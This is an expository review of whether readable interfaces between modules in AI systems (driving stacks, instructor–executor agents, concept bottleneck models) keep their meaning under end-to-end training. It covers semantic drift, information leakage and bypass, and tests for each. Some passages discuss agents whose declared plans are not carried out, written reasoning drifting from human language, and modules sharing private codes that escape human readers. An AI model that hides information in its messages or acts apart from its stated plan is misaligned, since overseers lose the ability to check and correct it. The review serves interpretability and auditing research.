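# Do intermediate interfaces keep their meaning once modular systems are trained end to end?

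## What is an interface between modules, and what would count as losing its meaning?

A modular AI system splits a task among modules, each with its own job, such as detecting objects or planning a path. The interface between two modules is what one passes to the next, which could be a list of objects, a sentence, or a vector of numbers. An interface in a form that people understand, such as a box around a cyclist or a line of English, is called a readable output. Vectors whose entries have no assigned human meaning are called latent features.

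Readable outputs are appealing because a person can look at them and judge whether the system has got the situation right. That judgement assumes that the rest of the system uses the output roughly as a person would. The assumption is reasonable when engineers design and train each module separately, but less so when they train all the modules together on the final result, because that result can improve even if a box or a word loses its ordinary meaning.

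### A driving stack and a pair of language agents

Self-driving software is the standard example. In a conventional stack, a perception module turns camera data into a list of detected objects, usually as three-dimensional boxes. A prediction module estimates where each object will move, a planning module computes a path around them, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) report that Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty modules in six layers. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) still describe the modular design as predominant and say that more and more of the modules contain learned components.

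"End-to-end" driving once meant a single network from camera pixels to steering angle, with no readable intermediate results. But many of the research systems that Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* keep structured intermediate results, including maps, tracked objects and predicted motion. They count as end-to-end because training couples these results through the planning objective.

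The language example comes from *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021). Its agents play a strategy game in which each side builds an army and tries to destroy the other's town centre. One network, the instructor, observes the game and picks one of 500 English orders, in the style of "attack with dragon". Another network, the executor, receives the order and chooses an action for every unit. The instructor samples a message m from I(m | o), where o is the observed state of the game, and the executor samples an action a from E(a | m, o). Because the executor also observes the game, it does not have to rely on the order.

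Larger language systems have the same structure with more parts. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents them as directed graphs. Each node is an operation, such as a call to a language model, a web search or a piece of code, and each edge carries one node's output to another.

### Training the parts separately or together

When modules are trained separately, each has its own target. Engineers train the detector to match boxes that people have drawn, and they might train the planner to take correct boxes as input and imitate human drivers. A box then means the same thing in the detector's output as in the planner's input, because human labellers fixed its meaning beforehand.

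The drawback is that people also decided what the interface leaves out, and no later module receives information that a box does not contain. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network with access to the image could infer that the car is there, but a planner that receives only object locations could not. They also point out that a detector trained for average precision treats all objects alike, although nearby moving ones matter most for driving.

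End-to-end training, or joint training, adjusts several modules at once to improve the final result, and it often succeeds. In *PilotRL* (2025), a planner and an executor trained separately performed 5.63% worse than one language model that learned both roles together.

When the interface consists of numbers, developers can train the modules jointly using gradients. The system plans a path, a loss function scores it, and the chain rule gives which way to move each of the planner's parameters to lower the loss. The same calculation continues backwards through the interface into the detector, so the detector also changes in whatever way lowers this loss, whether or not its boxes become more accurate.

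This calculation cannot be carried through words, because a choice between two words does not vary smoothly. Developers can use reinforcement learning instead. The agents try out messages and actions, and training makes the choices that preceded good outcomes more probable. Jacob and colleagues first train their agents to imitate human players, then give a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The wording of the orders is not part of the reward. Lee and colleagues describe another method, in which a language model criticises the system's output in prose and other model calls use the criticism to revise the prompts for each part.

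Developers who want the final result to improve and the interface to stay readable usually add interface supervision, a training term that rewards an intermediate output for matching human labels. The combined loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_interface

where L_task measures the error of the final result, L_interface measures the disagreement between the intermediate output and its labels, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Training gains from a rise of δ in the interface loss whenever the task loss falls by more than λδ in return. A positive λ thus puts a price on departing from the labels, without forbidding it.

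The clearest example is the concept bottleneck model, studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One network, g, predicts named concepts from an input, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. Another, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. Joint training minimises the error of f(g(x)) plus λ times the errors of the individual concepts. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training, which fits g to the labels and then fits f to g's predictions. The paper also tests independent training, where f learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only at test time. For the joint model of bird species, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01.

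### What people expect from a readable interface

Four benefits come up again and again in the case for modular design.

- **Finding the faulty part.** After a bad manoeuvre, engineers go through the intermediate outputs in order and look for the earliest error, for instance a missed pedestrian. Tampuu and colleagues count this as a major advantage of modular driving.
- **Checking outputs during operation.** Ullrich and colleagues hold that an AI component in a highly automated car must either never err or have a monitor that detects its errors and intervenes. Readable outputs give a monitor something to check.
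- **Replacing one part.** A team can improve the detector and leave the planner alone, so long as the boxes still serve their purpose.
- **Testing parts separately.** With fixed interfaces, engineers can establish the safety of one module and later update it without repeating the work for the whole car, provided that the module meets its specification.

Much of a system's auditability, the degree to which an outsider can check how it reached a decision and which part failed, depends on these four, which have different requirements. Fault-finding is informative only if the decision came through the interface. A monitor needs that too, along with an independent way to notice that a box is wrong. Replacement requires the new module and its old neighbours to use the interface in the same way. Separate testing requires the specification to cover everything that crosses the interface. Even then,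 separate testing has limits. Ullrich and colleagues warn that when modules depend on each other in both directions, circular reasoning may produce bad behaviour even if every value passed is permissible.

### Four ways an interface can fail

The simplest failure is inaccuracy. For example, a detector might miss a cyclist at night or place the box two metres too far to the left. Its output has kept its meaning, because it is still a claim about where cyclists are, even though the claim is false. Comparing the output with human labels on data held back from training reveals these errors.

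Semantic drift is a loss of meaning in the strict sense. After training, the modules produce a message or act on it in ways that no longer fit its ordinary meaning. In the strategy game, the order might be to create a swordman, but the executor trains a spearman. Jacob and colleagues observed this confusion and attribute it to the game's rules, which make spearmen slightly stronger overall, so misreading the order can be an advantage.

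The swap test checks for drift by pairing a module with a partner it was not trained with. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called such pairings cross-play and used them as an easily obtained indication of whether agents could coordinate with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the calculation. Researchers train the same method several times, let the first player from run i play with the second player from run j, and enter the score in row i and column j of a table. The diagonal holds the scores of partners that trained together. If its average is far above the average of the other entries, the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training run.

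Leakage means that an output carries information beyond what its label says, and that later modules use it. Suppose a detector reports "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.91 on dry roads and 0.94 on wet ones, and the planner has come to brake earlier at 0.94. A person reads "cyclist" both times. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage is present when

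I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the final answer. The representation then holds more information about the answer than the concept itself does. A similar inequality covers information about other concepts. Researchers have to estimate these quantities, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of the result depends on the classifier behind the estimate. There is also a cruder check. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, replace a model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. If accuracy falls, the model was using something that the rounding removed.

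A model that must recognise reptiles from a list of concepts without "scales" cannot do well on the listed concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts. This criterion seems right for correcting a model by hand, but it is much less useful for testing a module against its specification, because the specification doesn't cover the extra information.

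With bypass, the readable output may be accurate and conventional but not affect the decision, because information reaches the decision by another route. For example, a planner may receive raw camera features alongside the boxes and rely on the features. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports a possible example in language agents. Across three benchmarks, agents that wrote a plan and then acted preserved the plan's structure in only 22–45% of runs. This does not prove that the plan had no influence, since an agent may try to follow a plan and fail.

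An intervention test measures influence directly. The tester changes the intermediate output by hand, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the decision changes as the meaning implies. For example, deleting the cyclist's box should alter the path. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, apply this test to pairs of agents. They hold the receiver's observation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, intervene on the side channel instead. They replace it with a value that does not depend on the input and report the percentage of decisions that stay the same.

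### Why passing one test does not settle the others

The following table shows possible results of the four tests for one simplified case of each failure. The entries follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

| Case | Comparison with labels | Swap test | Leakage measure | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses cyclists at night; the planner responds correctly to every box | fails | passes | passes | passes |
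| The executor trains spearmen on "create swordman" | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| The decimals of the cyclist score encode a wet road | passes | fails | fails | can pass |
| The planner works from the camera image and makes no use of the boxes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Labels pass in three of the four rows because they concern only the sender. An instructor can issue exactly the orders a human would while the executor misreads them. A correct label also doesn't rule out extra content. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory's distinction between a sufficient representation, which retains all the information about a variable, and a minimal one, which contains nothing else. Accuracy is evidence only of sufficiency. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tried models with a single concept and concluded that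 the jointly trained one had learned information about the target beyond what it needed to predict the concept correctly.

The system in the bottom row passes the swap test because its planner makes no use of the boxes and so works equally well with any detector. A good swap result therefore means little until an intervention has shown that the interface matters. The result also depends on the choice of partner. If the rules of the game reward reading "swordman" as "spearman", modules from separate training runs may drift the same way and cooperate perfectly. Jacob and colleagues therefore include an instructor trained only to imitate people among the new partners.

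A failed swap is also ambiguous. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) paired a retrained planner with the original controller, and the combination failed even though the controller could reach the planner's subgoals. The paper attributes this to the controller not having adapted to the planner's new trajectories, which is more a mismatch of skills than of meanings.

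Leakage measures can also fail to show that a model ignores its concepts. On the two that Skirzyński and colleagues computed, the best of four architectures scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, practically no leakage, because it predicts its answer from the image and not from its concepts, so no extra information had to pass through them.

Interventions come closest to testing what an auditor wants to know, and they detect some drift as well as bypass. If an edit leaves the decision unchanged, that points to bypass, and if it changes the decision in the wrong direction, that points to drift. But interventions cover only the edits that someone thought to make. An executor could respond correctly to every edited order and still share a private code with its instructor, in which, for example, the same order twice in a row means retreat. A correct response to a hand-set value also doesn't show whether the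 detector would have supplied that value itself, which is why Koh and colleagues make the validity of their interventions depend on how accurate the predicted concepts are.

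## Why can training on the final result change what a message means?

Suppose that a detector f turns a camera image x into a message, and a planner g turns the message into a path. End-to-end training scores only the path, g(f(x)). Let φ be an invertible relabelling of the messages, for example one that swaps "cyclist" and "pedestrian" and leaves everything else alone. If the detector now sends φ(f(x)), and the planner applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ before it plans, the path is

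g(φ⁻¹(φ(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The car drives exactly as before, so the final loss is the same. But anyone reading the messages now finds "cyclist" wherever there is a pedestrian. More data would not help, because the two systems produce the same path for every possible image. Choosing between gradients and reinforcement learning would not help either, since both start from a score for the final result.

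The human reading of a message and a relabelled one give the same final loss, but training may still keep the human reading. When several solutions have the same loss, the one that training reaches depends on where it starts and on how easily the modules can express each solution.

The modules must also be able to compute φ and φ⁻¹. This is easy for simple relabellings, such as reordering the numbers at an interface. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) shows that many common networks still compute the same function after such a reordering, provided that the modules on both sides change to match. An interface of ten numbers has 3,628,800 possible orderings. A complicated φ is harder to compute, and the modules may have to use capacity on it that would otherwise have improved the final result.

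Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a reward based only on whether the answer is correct does not limit how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language.

### Do trained networks settle on different labels?

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, trained a network that compresses recordings of human movement into vectors and reconstructs the recordings. Two input modules, each with its own output module, fed the same shared network. In the strictest version of the experiment, both input modules received identical clips, so one might expect them to produce similar vectors.

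When the researchers took a clip's vector from one input module and looked for the closest vector from the other, it belonged to the same clip only 5.9–17.7% of the time. They then fitted a linear alignment between the two sets of vectors, using 20,942 pairs of clips, and on new clips the figure rose above 99.6%. Both modules had kept the information that identifies a clip, but they encoded it in different coordinates. The researchers explain this with the relabelling argument. If an encoder reorders its coordinates or flips their signs and the decoder compensates, the training loss stays the same, as long as the architecture allows it.

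These vectors never had a human meaning, so the experiment shows only that joint training doesn't create a common code by itself. Readable interfaces have an advantage because they usually start from a human code.

Cooperating agents have the same freedom. In the simplest game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Partners that trained together agreed on one of the nine and scored 1, but failed with partners from other training runs. The paper's solution is to shuffle the partner's labels at random during training. The players then chose the 0.9 lever, the only one they could identify without a label.

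This works for levers, but it would be a poor way to preserve the meanings of English words. The word "red" is an arbitrary label that people share, and agents trained with randomly shuffled words would learn not to rely on such labels.

### What ties a message to its meaning?

When a detector relabels its messages, they no longer match the human labels, so L_interface rises while L_task stays the same. Under interface supervision, any positive λ therefore gives the relabelled system a higher total loss. The size of λ matters only when departing from the labels also lowers L_task.

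A few labels can be enough to settle which meaning a network learns when several fit the final answers equally well. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to fix meanings that the network would otherwise have to infer from those answers. Brito and colleagues added 64 paired clips to training in a version where one input module received the movements as joint rotations. The closest vector then belonged to the same clip 88.4–90.3% of the time, but the modules were still not interchangeable, because the output modules reconstructed movements much less well from each other's vectors than from their own.

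Developers can also freeze the receiver. If they train only the detector, the planner cannot learn φ⁻¹, and a relabelled detector produces the same paths only if

g(φ(m)) = g(m)

for every message m that it sends. If the planner responds differently to every message, the only φ that satisfies this is the one that changes nothing. But if the planner treats two messages alike, the detector can swap them at no cost.

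*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving. A fixed rule makes the car stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A detector that learns only from the correct stop and go decisions can report every pedestrian as a red light and still get every decision right, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. If someone then reuses the detector in an ambulance whose rule allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

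*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the fixed rule. Checking only whether two labels can be swapped can miss these symmetries. The paper constructs a case in which no swap of two labels fits the rule, but a longer cycle of labels does.

Freezing the receiver still rules out many wrong solutions. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd or even. In a version with only a few low digits, when the receiver is a fixed rule, there are 64 ways to misread the digits and still get every answer right. When the model also learns the rule, about 100,000 wrong combinations of reading and rule get every answer right.

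The researchers also trained models on the task. One that had the correct rule scored 0.99 out of 1 on the answers but only 0.43 on the digits. A similar model that had to learn the rule scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.07 on the digits. Relabelling cannot explain the low digit scores, because the researchers first matched the model's labels to the true digits as well as they could. The second model had apparently merged digits. It scored 0.80 on a measure of merging, which corresponds to using two of the ten labels, enough to tell odd from even. When the task was to give the sum itself, the model with the correct rule scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits. In this setup, a model that misreads the digits cannot get all the sums right.

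A sender trained on the final result may lose any distinction that the result doesn't depend on. This goes beyond the relabelling argument, because once the sender uses the same message for two different things, nobody can tell from the message which one it refers to.

A third option is to let several senders share one receiver. If only one sender swaps "cyclist" and "pedestrian", the receiver cannot adapt to it without misreading the others, and the final result suffers. But if all the senders make the same swap, the receiver can adapt, and the total loss is again unchanged. Sharing a receiver therefore prevents private codes but still allows the senders to adopt a common code that differs from the human meaning. Preventing that requires at least one sender that keeps the human meaning, such as a person or a frozen module.

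Adding tasks to the same interface also helps, but it can still leave some wrong readings possible. Marconato and colleagues imagine a network that has seen only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and get both sums right. If it must also decide whether the first digit is larger than the second, that reading fails, but reading the images as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gets both tasks right.

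### A game with two words

Jacob and colleagues work out exactly how the starting point determines whether training ends with the human reading or a relabelled one. They use a small signalling game of the kind the philosopher David Lewis introduced in his 1969 book on convention. The instructor sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes the red or blue button. Red is correct for a triangle and blue for a square. A correct push earns a reward of 1, and the message doesn't affect the reward.

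Each agent has a single parameter between 0 and 1.

- θ_I is the probability that the instructor sends the conventional message, which is "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square.
- θ_E is the probability that the executor pushes the button that the message names.

The pair succeeds if both agents follow the convention or both reverse it, so the expected reward is

J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

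When both parameters are 1, J is 1 and the words have their ordinary meanings. J is also 1 when both are 0, but then "push red" leads the executor to push blue. Here φ swaps the two messages, which turns θ_I into 1 − θ_I and θ_E into 1 − θ_E and leaves the reward unchanged.

Training moves each parameter in the direction that raises the reward. The paper gives the gradients as

∂J/∂θ_I = θ_E − ½

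∂J/∂θ_E = θ_I − ½

(Differentiating J as written above gives twice these values. A constant factor changes how quickly the agents learn but not where they end up, so it only rescales time.)

The executor's gradient depends only on the instructor. If the instructor uses the conventional message less than half the time, the executor gets more reward by moving away from the convention, no matter how well it interpreted the messages at first. The instructor adapts to the executor in the same way.

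Proposition 1 of the paper states that if θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, the pair undergoes semantic drift and θ_E converges to 0. The proof treats training as continuous, as if each step were infinitely small. Adding the two gradients shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 changes at a rate equal to itself, so its magnitude grows exponentially and its sign stays the same. Subtracting one gradient from the other shows that the gap θ_E − θ_I shrinks exponentially. The agents therefore come to agree on a convention, and which one depends on whether θ_I + θ_E started above or below 1.

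### A worked example

Let the instructor start at θ_I = 0.3 and the executor at θ_E = 0.6. The executor interprets the words better than chance, but the instructor uses them worse than chance. The two values sum to 0.9, so the proposition predicts drift.

Under the paper's gradients, θ_I + θ_E − 1 equals −0.1e^t and θ_E − θ_I equals 0.3e^(−t). Half the total of these two is

θ_E − ½ = 0.15e^(−t) − 0.05e^t

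The first term represents the executor's original advantage and shrinks. The second grows and overtakes the first when e^(2t) = 3, at t ≈ 0.55. After that, the executor pushes the other button more often than the one the message names.

| Time t | θ_I | θ_E | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
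| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the instructor moves slightly towards the convention, because the executor mostly follows it, and the executor moves away from it, because the instructor mostly doesn't. But the instructor started 0.2 below ½ and the executor only 0.1 above, so the executor changes twice as fast and crosses ½ first. After that both move away from the convention. The executor, which followed the words 60% of the time at first, ends up always reversing them. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise steadily from 0.46 to 1.

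Now start the instructor at 0.5 instead and leave the executor at 0.6. The sum is 1.1, and the solution becomes

θ_E − ½ = 0.05e^(−t) + 0.05e^t

Both terms are positive, so θ_E never falls below 0.6, and both agents reach 1 at about t = 2.3. The final reward is the same as before, but this time the message "push red" has its literal meaning.

The result is also narrow. An executor that starts at 0.6 avoids drift if the instructor starts above 0.4, and an executor that starts at 0.9 avoids it if the instructor starts above 0.1. If both agents start better than chance, this game never produces drift. A quarter of all starting points with θ_E above ½ lead to drift, but this fraction doesn't estimate how often drift happens in practice, because nobody chooses starting points evenly.

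The agents are also much simpler than real ones. Each has only one parameter, so it cannot merge the two messages or learn one word without the other. Unlike the networks in the paper's strategy game, the agents have no pretraining on language, so their only connection to English is the starting value of θ_E.

### One executor with two instructors

The second half of the analysis adds a second task with the opposite reward, in which blue is correct for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own instructor, with parameters θ_I1 and θ_I2, and both instructors send messages to the same executor. The parameter θ_I2 is still the probability of sending "push red" for a triangle, so the second instructor uses English correctly when θ_I2 is 0.

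Under Proposition 2, there is no semantic drift if the executor starts above ½ and the two instructors start at the same value. That value can be anything, even one that would have caused drift in the first game.

The executor's gradient shows why. It now has one term from each task, with opposite signs because the rewards are opposite:

½(θ_I1 − ½) − ½(θ_I2 − ½) = ½(θ_I1 − θ_I2)

Suppose, as before, that both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. The first task pushes the executor away from the convention with a term of −0.1, and the second pushes it back with +0.1, so the executor doesn't move at first. But the instructors' gradients are ½(θ_E − ½) and −½(θ_E − ½), so with θ_E at 0.6 the first instructor's parameter rises and the second's falls. Both are learning to use the words as the executor understands them. The difference θ_I1 − θ_I2 then becomes positive, which pushes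 the executor further towards the convention.

The solution in the paper contains only the executor's own starting value:

θ_E(t) − ½ = ½(θ_E(0) − ½)(e^(t/√2) + e^(−t/√2))

The last bracket starts at 2 and grows, so an executor that starts above ½ rises steadily until it reaches 1.

The opposition between the tasks is essential. If both instructors had the same task and started at 0.3, both terms would be −0.1, and the executor would drift as it did with one instructor. Opposing tasks help because they require different actions in the same situation, so no single misreading suits both instructors at the start.

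The equal starting values are just as important. If the first instructor starts at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, the executor's gradient begins at −0.1. Under the paper's equations, θ_E then falls below ½ while θ_I1 is still smaller than θ_I2, and the executor ends up reversing the words. The fully reversed solution, with θ_I1 = 0, θ_I2 = 1 and θ_E = 0, still earns the maximum reward in both tasks, so sharing the executor does not make the human reading score higher. It only removes the initial push away from that reading, which requires the two instructors' errors to cancel at least approximately.

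Developers can arrange this by copying one instructor's parameters to all the others before joint training begins, as Jacob and colleagues did in their strategy game. The proof covers only agents with one parameter, so experiments are needed to test whether the cancellation also occurs in networks with millions of parameters.

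## Does labelling the interface during training protect its meaning?

Interface supervision penalises a relabelled message because it no longer matches the human labels. But it only slightly penalises a message that matches its label and also carries other information. Concept bottleneck models are useful for studying this difference because researchers can train one architecture on the same labels independently, sequentially or jointly and compare the results.

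### One architecture trained three ways

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first contained 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded ten concepts for each, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The second contained 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

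For joint training, they picked the λ that gave the most accurate final answers while concept accuracy stayed high. That λ was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The table gives errors on new images. Knee errors are root mean square errors, with severity graded from 0 to 3, and bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
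| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The network in the last row has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to recover the concepts from its internal activations.

Joint training did little harm to label accuracy. It gave the lowest concept error of the four approaches on birds and was only slightly worse than the alternatives on knees. The jointly trained bird model would be the best choice if label accuracy were a sufficient test of meaning.

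The researchers then simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones and having f recompute the answer. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, because its f had been trained on true concepts.

But one joint model, which Koh and colleagues trained on knee data with λ = 0.01, had slightly higher error when they gave it the true concepts. Its f evidently relied on something in the predicted values that the true values lacked.

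Correcting the bird models raised another problem, because f received unbounded scores instead of probabilities in the sequential and joint versions, and no score obviously meant "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a joint model whose f received probabilities, corrections worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that probabilities make training harder. Another possible reason is that a wider range of values leaves more room for information about the species.

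### How a correct concept can carry the answer

In a hypothetical example, a model whose only concept is "dark wings" must tell two equally common species apart. Both species have dark wings, so the concept's true value is always "yes" and doesn't help distinguish them.

1. The detector gives the first species a score of 0.80 and the second a score of 0.90.
2. A person reads both as "yes", which is correct. Concept accuracy is 100%.
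3. The next module learns that 0.80 means the first species and 0.90 the second, so its answers are also 100% correct.

The true concept carries no information about the species, so I(C; Y) = 0. The score fully determines the species, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit. The condition for task leakage, I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), holds by the largest possible margin, even though every concept prediction is correct.

The concept loss does penalise this code. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a correct "yes" at probability p has a loss of −ln p, which is 0.223 at 0.80 and 0.105 at 0.90. Compared with scoring every bird 0.90, the code raises the average concept loss by 0.059, but it cuts the task loss from ln 2 = 0.693, the loss from guessing, to nearly zero. The code therefore lowers the total training loss as long as λ is below 0.693/0.059, or about 12.

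A larger λ doesn't reliably prevent this either, because the detector can use a code that adds less to the label loss. If it scores the two species 0.98 and 0.99, the label loss is only 0.005 higher than if it scored both 0.99, and λ would have to exceed 130 to outweigh the code's benefit. In practice noise limits how close the scores can get, but the example shows that labels are weak protection here, because they penalise a score for being far from the correct answer and a useful code needs only small differences.

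Now suppose an expert confirms that the wings are dark and sets the concept to 1.0. The next module receives the same value for both species. It will probably classify both as the second species, since 1.0 is closer to 0.90, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Correct input from an expert also made the knee model with λ = 0.01 worse.

### Sequential training can leak too

The obvious remedy is sequential training, in which the detector g never receives a signal about the final answer. One might therefore expect g not to encode it.

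The one-concept knee models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* seemed to support this. The paper compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' errors were lower, at 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The sequential models' errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, and the paper concluded that they performed much like the oracle and had no incentive to learn about the answer.

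But the sequential models had lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth. On the sixth, for example, their error was 0.61 against the oracle's 0.70. A predicted concept can only be more useful than its true label if it contains information the label doesn't. Some of that information could be harmless, such as a fractional grade where the radiologist had to choose a whole one, but by the inequality it still counts as leakage.

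Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training in a case where the true concept values could not help with the task. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept network, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the concept network's two probabilities. The model was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on equal numbers of odd and even digits.

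Their explanation is that a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even if both get a low score for "is a 4", the scores are likely to differ. The second network can use those differences to estimate which digit the image shows. Because graded scores preserve part of the layout of the data, they help the second network tell odd digits from even ones, even though the first network wasn't trained for that task.

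Because sequentially trained concept scores can leak, later papers cannot treat sequential training as a guarantee against leakage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls its sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the task loss cannot change the concepts. Its bird model reached 72.09% accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.75% with all 112. The paper attributes this small gap to a good choice of the 16, which may be right, but the comparison does not rule out leakage as part of the reason.

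Rounding the concepts to yes or no is a stronger remedy. In the experiment with digits, every score would become "no", leaving no information to exploit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared graded and rounded scores on artificial tasks whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy was high with graded scores but fell to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

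Mahinpei and colleagues still doubt that rounding is fully safe. They found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together capture a surprising amount of information about an image. A model can therefore predict well from named concepts that have nothing to do with the answer. This isn't leakage in the sense of the inequality, because the true values of those concepts hold the same information. But rounded concepts can leak through their mistakes. For example, if a detector wrongly reported a 4 whenever it was shown a 9, each false "yes" would identify an odd digit.

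The labels can add to the problem. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. Training on such labels rewards a detector for recognising the species and inferring the wings from it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and found that predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird in both joint and independent models. The paper warns, however, that these maps may be poorly suited to concept models.

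### How much leaks, and why

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the inequality into a score for each concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the concepts-task leakage (CTL) score runs from 0 to 1. It would be 1 in the example with dark wings. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

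A subtraction like this can hide leakage. A poor detector might lose half of the concept's information about the answer and add an equal amount of information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept, giving a score of zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concept adds about the answer when the true concept is already known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate generally fell when they built in less leakage. It was sometimes negative, though the true quantity cannot be.

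Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked identical by ordinary measures. In one pair, the models classified rendered shapes into twelve classes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, which changed only the decimals because every yes-or-no prediction was already correct. The λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy, but the λ = 0.01 model ended up 67 percentage points below a classifier trained on the true concepts.

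The CTL score's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. The researchers also varied the models' design and found four causes of leakage.

- **Weak supervision.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. At values of about 10 and more, some models failed to learn the task, and in others leakage went up again.
- **A roomy format.** Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, even when λ was high.
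- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts that the task requires increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A final module that is too simple.** If the correct rule was non-linear and f could only learn a linear one, leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the detector did part of f's work in advance.

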